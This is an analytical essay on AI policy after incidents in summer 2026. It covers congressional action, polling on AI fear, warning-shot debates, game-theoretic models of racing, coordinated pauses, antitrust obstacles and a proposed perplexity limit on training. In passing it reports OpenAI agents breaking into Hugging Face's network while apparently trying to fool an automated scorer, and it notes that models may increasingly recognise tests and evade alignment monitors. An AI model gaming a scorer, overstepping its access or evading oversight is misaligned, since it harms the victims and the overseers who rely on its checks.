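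All four were responding to a story that came with no test records, so whether each response was reasonable depends on what it asked for. Examiners and hearings cost little and would help establish whether the sources were right, so anonymous testimony is enough to justify them. A halt to advanced development would cost far more, so to justify it Sanders needs either stronger evidence than the Axios story or a very high estimate of the harm. His estimate is very high. AP reports that he has since called AI development a national emergency and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

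The new Democratic majority will find it easier to get evidence than to pass laws. From January, it will control the committees, which can compel companies to produce documents and witnesses without the president's consent. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about "new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The logs that House members requested in August but did not receive are an obvious target. A subpoena can't stop a model, but it could turn some of the partial evidence from 2026 into evidence that outsiders can examine.

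Legislation needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Some Republicans are interested. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has a Republican among its three leaders. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out why and inform Congress.

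Since the election, Trahan has also been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Democrats also disagree about procedure. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, but some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a similar panel in their chamber because it would take work from their committees.

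The hardest dispute may be over state laws. In June, Trahan's office wrote in a document that a draft federal bill would have "federalized" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Roll Call, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Companies want a single national standard, so this change removes much of their reason to support the bill. Democrats have less reason to give up the state laws because in November they also won full control of six more state governments.

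## Does evidence of danger change public opinion?

Most Americans already had a poor opinion of AI before the incidents of summer 2026. It is harder to tell whether the incidents lowered that opinion further, because this requires polls that asked the same question before and after.

### Worry grew before the summer

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the full series of results.

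| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when people were getting to know ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Prominent scientists also began to warn of human extinction in 2023, so the surveys don't show how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT and how much to the warnings. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults for the latest round and finished on 28 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the 2026 figure is only a baseline for measuring the attack's effect on opinion.

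Other surveys found that opinion had worsened more recently, though still before July. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) found in May that attitudes had become less positive, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

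### Before and after the incidents

Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, which makes its polls the best comparison across the summer. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, puts the share expecting more harm than good at 53%, down from 55% in March. Between the two polls, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of both companies called for a slower pace. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults in March, and if the September sample was about as large, the true share is unlikely to have risen by more than two or three points.

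However, the question is about daily life. Someone could become much more afraid of AI agents that break into computer networks and still expect AI to help with their own work.

Reuters and Ipsos ask a broader question, whether AI is having a negative impact on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% of 1,277 adults thought so in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points between two samples of that size more than one time in ten. People could already have read about the Hugging Face attack by August, so any real increase would more likely reflect September's warnings and resignations.

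The polling company YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% of 1,989 people in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% of 1,110 people in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Concern declined over those 20 months even though models improved greatly, so it doesn't simply follow capability. YouGov found that concern rose again during 2025, still well before the incidents.

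By September 2026, the increase was concentrated among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern among 61% of liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, compared with 45%. The incidents may have contributed, but a comparison over three years can't show when opinion changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the same divide in another poll that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. One plausible reason for the divide is that President Trump called the fears a hoax, which would lead people who trust him to give the same news less weight.

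The evidence is therefore consistent with a moderate rise in fear of catastrophe among liberals and almost no change in how Americans expect AI to affect their own lives. It doesn't fit a sudden, general change in public opinion.

### How many people fear extinction?

Single polls can give a much more dramatic impression. In Quinnipiac's headline figure for September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month that measured how large respondents thought the risk was. The October survey in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) also measured this. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument from before the attack.

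| Source and date | What people assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Blaze, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| ABC News, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% saw a high risk |
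| Jain, 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said it is likely |

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could honestly say that they are somewhat concerned and that the risk is not high, so the 73% doesn't measure how many people expect a disaster. It also isn't good evidence that the summer's events frightened anyone, because YouGov had already found in December 2025 that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

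Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruit people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, even though the questions and answer options differed.

### Do people want a pause?

Support for slowing down is broad, but it shrinks as proposals become more drastic. The questions below come from the same polls, except for one from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters.

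| Source | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Fox News | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| The Straits Times | Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
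| The Straits Times | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| The Blaze | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Surprisingly, the questions that mention a drawback or a rival country get the largest majorities for caution. This is probably because of how they word the cautious option. Hardly anyone objects to "careful" or "safe and responsible" development, and a respondent may assume that careful American companies would stay ahead anyway. None of these questions asks whether people would accept a pause if it meant falling behind China. The comparison is also rough, since the pollsters used different samples and methods. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a pollster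 would have to mention it to a random half of one sample.

In 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. The poll presented the argument that America must beat China in five different ways, and a majority rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that an earlier poll for the same institute found 72% in favour of slowing AI down and 8% in favour of speeding it up. Support for a slower pace therefore predates the incidents by at least three years.

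CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in its September poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also wanted to slow down. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. They can have both only if China slows down as well, or if America's lead is large enough to give up some of it. Among people asked separately about priorities in an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same of competing with China. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that 64% considered development too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

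Opinions like these put little pressure on politicians if people don't vote based on them. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it off the list, and they made up over 90% of those who thought extinction likely. Some may have given a dramatic answer they don't believe. Others may think that no politician can help. A truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about killer robots said he had no way to control what happens. The poll predates the attack, so it can't show whether AI mattered more to voters in November.

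### What a warning does to the person who reads it

Polls taken before and after a warning can't isolate its effect, because other news arrives in between. Choosing at random who sees the warning is a better way to measure it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

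Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions, which worried them considerably more than extinction did. Quinnipiac's respondents had similar priorities even after the summer's incidents. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

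The experiments are good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out ordinary readers' other worries. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures. A survey respondent can report high concern about every risk, but a legislative committee has limited time, and an afternoon spent on extinction can't be spent on surveillance. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and those reactions may fade within days.

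Hoes and Gilardi varied the message, so their results don't show whether the messenger matters. It could matter a great deal, because 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Readers might discount a chief executive's warning for that reason, or find it more convincing because it seems to be against the company's interest. An experiment could randomly attribute the same warning to a chief executive, a government tester or a researcher who has just resigned, then measure readers' concern, trust in the companies and support for rules.

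### Why an event can matter more than a majority

A worried public doesn't produce a law by itself. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three things that develop largely independently: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, including elections and the public mood. When all three line up, a "policy window" opens and someone who has been promoting a proposal can get it adopted. The window usually closes quickly because officials move on to other problems.

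In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows, which he called focusing events. They are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn about them at almost the same time. Earthquakes led to more sustained policy work than hurricanes, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to use each earthquake to argue for its proposals, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

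The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example of a disaster that led to legislation. When the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Legislators already had drafts to work from, and nobody could dispute the damage to the coast.

### Would a warning shot help?

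Writers on AI risk call a serious but limited incident that reveals a danger before a catastrophe a "warning shot". They disagree about whether a warning shot would lead to a sensible response.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave an influential reason to doubt that evidence of danger changes public opinion. Yudkowsky cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Among those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In his view, most people who see smoke already suspect a fire, and an alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He argued that no event will make it similarly acceptable to act on the approach of AI that matches human abilities, because people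 can explain away each advance and experts often fail to foresee a breakthrough even shortly before it happens.

Yudkowsky's essay is about recognising that such AI is near, so it applies only indirectly to accidents. The jump in Pew's figures in 2023 also suggests that people can react together to an advance in AI. But they reacted by becoming concerned, and he was writing about whether they would act.

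Nate Soares argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that an AI accident would probably not stop AI development. His example was COVID-19, which killed millions of people but didn't persuade governments to ban gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. He pointed to a grant for such work from the US National Institutes of Health. AI would probably be harder to stop, because it is one of the world's richest industries, while gain-of-function research is a small field with few commercial interests behind it.

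One reply is that the pandemic was an ambiguous warning about laboratories, because scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from one. Another is that few people had organised to use the warning. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter asked who was building grassroots support for pandemic preparedness. A second commenter knew of nobody doing it very seriously, and a campaign group that somebody suggested had paused its operations. On Birkland's account, we should expect failure in those conditions. Soares's example is also out of date, because in May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a suspension of other federally funded work of that kind until a new policy was ready. The order came five years after the pandemic began, from a president who blamed a laboratory for it, so it supports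 a weaker version of Soares's view, that warnings can work, but slowly and through politics.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* emphasizes preparation. Its writer saw ChatGPT's arrival as a warning shot, but only after spending years working out what different AI abilities would imply. The writer thinks earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. *Preparing for a warning shot* agrees that preparation is neglected, especially for ambiguous incidents, and argues that limited public failures now seem more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed.

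Some who are more hopeful that evidence can change opinion have tried to specify what would be convincing. A contributor to the forum discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thinks catching a model subverting security measures would be enough, if only an escape attempt could explain what it did. The contributor doubts that milder cases would work, and worries that a model able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe some other way.

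### The summer of 2026 as a test

The Hugging Face attack was a milder case by that standard. The agents defeated security measures, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. Readers could take this as proof that developers can't control their models or as a story about a badly designed test. Hugging Face was also the only obvious victim, and the exposure of four private code repositories didn't produce pictures like those of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska.

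The small movement in the polls supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view. The events at OpenAI also support it, since staff noticed early signs of trouble and let the test continue, much like the people who stayed seated in the smoke-filled room experiment.

Politicians reacted faster than the public. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the end of September six companies had signed the White House accord. California had passed its reporting law the year before, so legislators had a model to copy. Soares underestimates this kind of response, though the accord is voluntary and a quick response isn't necessarily well designed.

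In Kingdon's terms, the problem had become visible and several proposals existed, but political support was missing because the president opposed new restraints and the public gave AI a low priority. The November elections changed control of Congress, but the president stayed in office.

By early December, fewer than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, which is too soon for the lack of a federal law to show that the pessimists were right. Congress took 17 months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though the damage was far more visible and it had older drafts to work from. No one is known to have died from the summer's events, so they are also weak evidence of how people would respond to an incident that killed someone.

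## Why does competition make it hard to stop, and could rivals stop together?

Evidence that a model is dangerous also shows rival developers that the ability is achievable, and often that it is valuable. A model that finds unknown flaws in web browsers threatens everyone who uses a browser, but security companies and governments will also pay for it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, regulators could take the news as a reason for caution, and competitors as a reason to train a similar model sooner.

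Keeping quiet can itself alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

OpenAI faced this trade-off in November 2026, when it released figures on how well its models predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but argues that the need for shared safety measures matters more. The figures also indicate roughly how well a model had to predict text before it began solving open problems in mathematics, which is useful to anyone deciding how much to spend on training.

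### What racing models predict

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

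The result depends on enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, but if it is too careful, the other team can overtake it by taking more risk. At full enmity, the other team will accept almost any risk to avoid losing, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity were 0.4, the same lead would allow a safety of 0.5.

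The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table gives the average chance, calculated from the model's rules, for two teams whose skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own skill | 50% | 0% |
| Their own skill only | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors emphasise the surprising conclusion that information increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about skill can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, so it cuts less. But the right-hand column shows that information can also reduce the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, teams that know both skills are safer on average than teams that know only their own. Some races are lopsided, and a leader that knows it is at least 0.5 ahead doesn't need to take any risk,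 although one that knows it is only 0.05 ahead will accept a 90% chance of disaster.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also treat the effect of information as depending on the conditions of the race between states. Openness is therefore neither safe nor dangerous in itself. In the calculation above, the danger arises when enmity is high and both sides know the race is close.

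These predictions rest on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that each team chooses its level of safety once, with no chance to negotiate. Real companies share the market, and customers may prefer a safer product, so careful work can sometimes help a company compete. The model also assumes that everyone judges the risk correctly, which is hard to believe given the long argument over Mythos Preview.

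Still, it suggests outsiders should be careful about which facts they ask developers to publish. An incident report helps the public judge the danger and reveals fairly little about who is ahead. A precise comparison of unreleased models could show several companies that they are nearly level. A regulator could get that information in confidence instead.

### Two companies deciding whether to stop

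A simpler game shows why a company might continue even when it believes the danger is real. All the numbers are invented. Two companies each decide whether to stop training more capable models. Being alone in front is worth 10, an equal position is worth 5 to each, and falling behind is worth 0. If either company continues, each faces a probability q of a disaster that costs it 30. One company's average results are:

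| | The other stops | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 5 | −30q |
| It continues | 10 − 30q | 5 − 30q |

If the other company continues, a company that stops falls behind and the danger remains, so continuing is better by 5 whatever q is. If the other company stops, continuing is better only when 10 − 30q is more than 5, which means q is below 1/6.

When q is below 1/6, each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 5 − 30q each, which is 2 at q = 0.1, although they would have got 5 each by stopping together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading the companies that the danger is real doesn't solve it, because they may already agree that it is.

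Above 1/6, each company now prefers to stop if the other stops, but still prefers to continue if the other continues. It is therefore stable for both to stop or for both to continue. If the companies don't trust each other, they both continue, which is the worse outcome.

At q = 0.25, continuing gives 2.5 if the other company stops and −2.5 if it doesn't. Stopping gives 5 or −7.5. If p is the probability that the other company will stop, stopping is better on average when:

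5p − 7.5(1 − p) > 2.5p − 2.5(1 − p)

This works out to p > 2/3, so a company should stop only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. For any q above 1/6, the threshold is 1/(6q), which is 83% at q = 0.2 and 33% at q = 0.5.

Suppose one company's own tests convince it that q is 0.25. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is also convinced, and it expects an unconvinced rival to continue. The chance that the rival stops is then at most 60%, which is less than two-thirds, so the convinced company continues. If the rival is just as convinced and has the same doubt, it continues too. Each then has an expected payoff of −2.5, when it could have had 5. A company that sincerely warns of catastrophe may therefore keep training because it doubts that its rival is convinced.

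Stopping together is harder with more companies. Six companies signed the White House accord in September. If each thought that each of the others was 90% likely to stop, independently, it would put the chance that all five others stop at 59%, which is still too low at q = 0.25.

The game makes stopping look harder than it is in one respect, because it assumes that one company stopping alone does nothing to reduce the danger. If one company's stop would reduce q from 0.25 to below about 0.08, it should stop whatever its rival does. That could be true of a developer far ahead of the others, or one whose models are unusually risky. Sharing the gains would also make stopping easier. If a company that stopped alone still got 2 instead of 0, it would need to be only 55% sure that its rival would stop too.

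### Competition clauses in safety frameworks

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of the framework, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a different clause about rivals, which allows the company to relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February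 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures there might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do research on the most advanced models. This is the cell of the game in which one company stops, the other continues, and the danger remains. Honesty is another reason not to promise unconditionally to stop, since a company that knows it would break the promise under pressure misleads the public by making it.

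Critics reply that such clauses are least likely to stop anyone when stopping matters most. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so a policy that requires a pause only when the company has one wouldn't require anyone to pause. The company also decides for itself whether it is ahead. A competitor who reads that Anthropic would keep going in an equal race has less reason to expect it to stop, and so less reason to stop too. A promise to stop if the others stop would protect a company from falling behind equally well, and it would make rivals more confident that the company would stop.

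Public calls for restraint haven't yet become promises of this kind. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". OpenAI has been a little more forthcoming. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. The commentary *an alien mind jakub pachocki warns us* summarises him as saying that OpenAI will hold back alone if it must, but can't solve the problem alone. These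 statements carry more weight because OpenAI did interrupt some of its training in 2026.

Pachocki also considers the best reason to keep training much more capable models quickly to be that defenders will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act, and invent new kinds of protection. In the same passage, reproduced in Willison (2026), he adds that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. The defensive argument is good if the new model reaches defenders early enough to be useful. However, the flaws that Mythos Preview found have been slow to get fixed, which suggests that finding weaknesses faster isn't enough when repairs can't keep up.

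### Would stopping hand the lead to China?

American companies could perhaps agree among themselves to stop, under an agreement enforced by American law, but it would not bind developers in China. Opponents of stopping argue that Chinese companies would catch up with American ones and then overtake them, and that the Chinese government could use the most capable systems for surveillance, cyberattacks and military power. The world would then face the same technical dangers, and the United States would have less influence over how anyone handles them. People who hold this view can believe that disaster is quite likely and still think that stopping alone would make things worse.

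One reply is that a government gains nothing from winning a race to build a system it can't control. A system that escapes its developer's control would be an asset to neither the United States nor China. On this view, racing is self-defeating because speed makes loss of control more likely.

Both arguments can be right under different assumptions, as another invented example shows. Suppose racing raises America's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, but raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 25%. Winning has a value of 10 and losing control has a value of −30. Whether America should race then depends on how bad it would be for China to win.

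| Value to America of a Chinese win | Average result of racing | Average result of going slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 3.25 |
| −30, as bad as losing control | −6 | −11 |

Whether America should race depends on how bad a Chinese win would be compared with losing control of AI. This comparison is the enmity in Armstrong and his co-authors' model. America should slow down if a Chinese win would only mean missing out on the benefits of winning, but it should race if a Chinese win would be as bad as losing control, even though racing makes loss of control five times as likely. The argument so often turns into one about the Chinese government because two people can agree on every technical estimate and still disagree about whether to race.

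The size of the lead also matters. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months to work on safety and still be in front, but a six-week lead is too short for that. Rivals can also shorten a lead by stealing a model, learning from its answers, or seeing from its release which approach worked. Racing to extend a lead may therefore help China too if American companies can't protect what they build.

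If rivals slowed down together, none would have to choose between stopping and keeping up. The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a series of talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

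As announced, neither the channel nor the talks limit what anyone may train, but the channel could still be useful. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation, and a record of honest reports would give each side some reason to trust the other's later promises.

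An agreement to slow down would need a way for each side to check that the others were complying. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to detect them. Training an AI model is more like an underground test. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate how much power it uses, but they can't tell from the images whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers.

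### The five steps of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that rival developers stop together each time someone finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. Earlier calls for a moratorium were instead for stopping all advanced development at once.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, stops releasing them, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
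3. Other developers learn of the failure from the company, from a public announcement or from a third party. They then pause the same activities.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme pauses publishing because research on a dangerous model can help others build one. Step 3 creates the same problem, because rivals learn from the notice that the ability is within reach. The notice is safe only if they all stop. The scheme also depends on keeping the most advanced models closed, since developers can't withdraw open-weight ones.

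Alaga and Schuett leave open two of the hardest questions: where to set the threshold for failure and which models count as "similar". The threshold has to be high enough that pauses are rare and low enough to catch real dangers. If "cannot rule out" had counted as a failure in 2026, OpenAI's 7 August announcement about GPT-6 Astra would have stopped the industry on preliminary evidence. Requiring a firm Critical rating would have let everyone else continue for another 25 days. Competitors would also have had a strong incentive to argue that their own models were different.

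They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public may never learn that a model failed |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other developers | Most exposed to antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | Covers only companies that sign up |
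| Legal duty | The law | Needs legislation, and stops at the border |

In the two-company game, a promise helps if it makes each side more confident that the other will stop. A shared auditor could do more by giving every company the same result at the same time, so none has to guess whether its rivals have seen the evidence. A law can change the payoffs. If continuing carried a penalty of more than 5, each company would do better to stop, whatever the other did and however small the danger.

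Of 51 experts in a survey that the proposal cites, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This shows strong support for the principle, but the survey didn't test whether companies would give up sales while a competitor decided whether to follow.

### Antitrust law and cheating

Competition law is largely meant to prevent the kind of coordination between rivals that this scheme requires. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among the largest AI companies to withhold their best products resembles a cartel's agreement to limit supply. Those who suspect regulatory capture would point out that such an agreement could also keep prices high and protect the companies from newcomers.

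Good intentions may not be a legal defence for rivals that agree to stop together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself threatened public safety. A short pause after a specific dangerous finding might be easier to justify than a permanent ban on price competition, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that argument without a court decision or a new law.

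Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could avoid some of the legal problems, for instance by running the tests and sending out the notices so that rivals never negotiate with one another. This protects the companies less if they have agreed in advance to pause when notified, because they have still made an agreement. The companies could also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan. A legal duty to pause is the cleanest solution, because companies can obey a law without making any agreement with their rivals.

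Verification is at least as difficult. By default, the scheme relies on goodwill, so the proposal suggests protecting whistleblowers, writing the duty to test into binding contracts, and giving an auditor, an industry body or a regulator the right to read documents and interview staff. On the audit scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, finding large undisclosed training runs would require a level AAL-3 audit, and finding small ones would require AAL-4, which in January they considered infeasible. Embedded evaluators might notice a secret run sooner if the company let them see all of its computing.

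Imperfect checks can deter cheating if penalties are high enough. In the game, the penalty needs to exceed 5 if cheating is always punished. If inspectors would catch a cheat only a quarter of the time, it needs to exceed 20, twice the value of being alone in front. Few voluntary agreements include a penalty that severe.

### A limit based on perplexity

Another drawback of using dangerous-capability tests to trigger a pause is that the dangerous model already exists when it fails the test. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS notes. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit that could apply earlier, based on a measure that developers already track during training.

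Language models learn by predicting the next token, or word fragment. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

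OpenAI tests its models on text kept out of their training, currently a snapshot of its own code. It links several scores to the abilities that appeared at each. The middle column below converts each score into a typical probability, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in the field.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
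| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The last range is about as far from 0.76 as GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what abilities will appear in that range and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current alignment checks to work less well by then, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

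He believes time is short because AI may soon speed up the research behind these scores. OpenAI gave its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one suddenly began to solve many. He thinks something similar could happen in research on training methods as soon as 2027. A limit on perplexity would still apply then, because it depends on how good the model is, not on whether people or machines designed it.

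Under the proposal, developers would first publish their scores and find a fair way to compare them. Before anyone uses a model in the 0.68–0.70 range, they would agree on how to evaluate it and how to challenge the developer's argument that it is safe. They would then set a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and name a concrete safety milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. No developer would cross the limit until the industry had reached the milestone. Developers could then set a second limit and milestone.

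A developer could often see it was about to cross such a limit. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final score on its internal code from smaller training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, though nobody can yet predict a model's hacking ability so precisely. Unlike a pause, a limit lets companies that are behind keep improving until they reach it, while the leader has to wait. Because the leader gives up the most, the proposal is somewhat more credible coming from a company near the front, unless OpenAI eventually asks for a limit at a score it has already passed.

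### Would the limit work?

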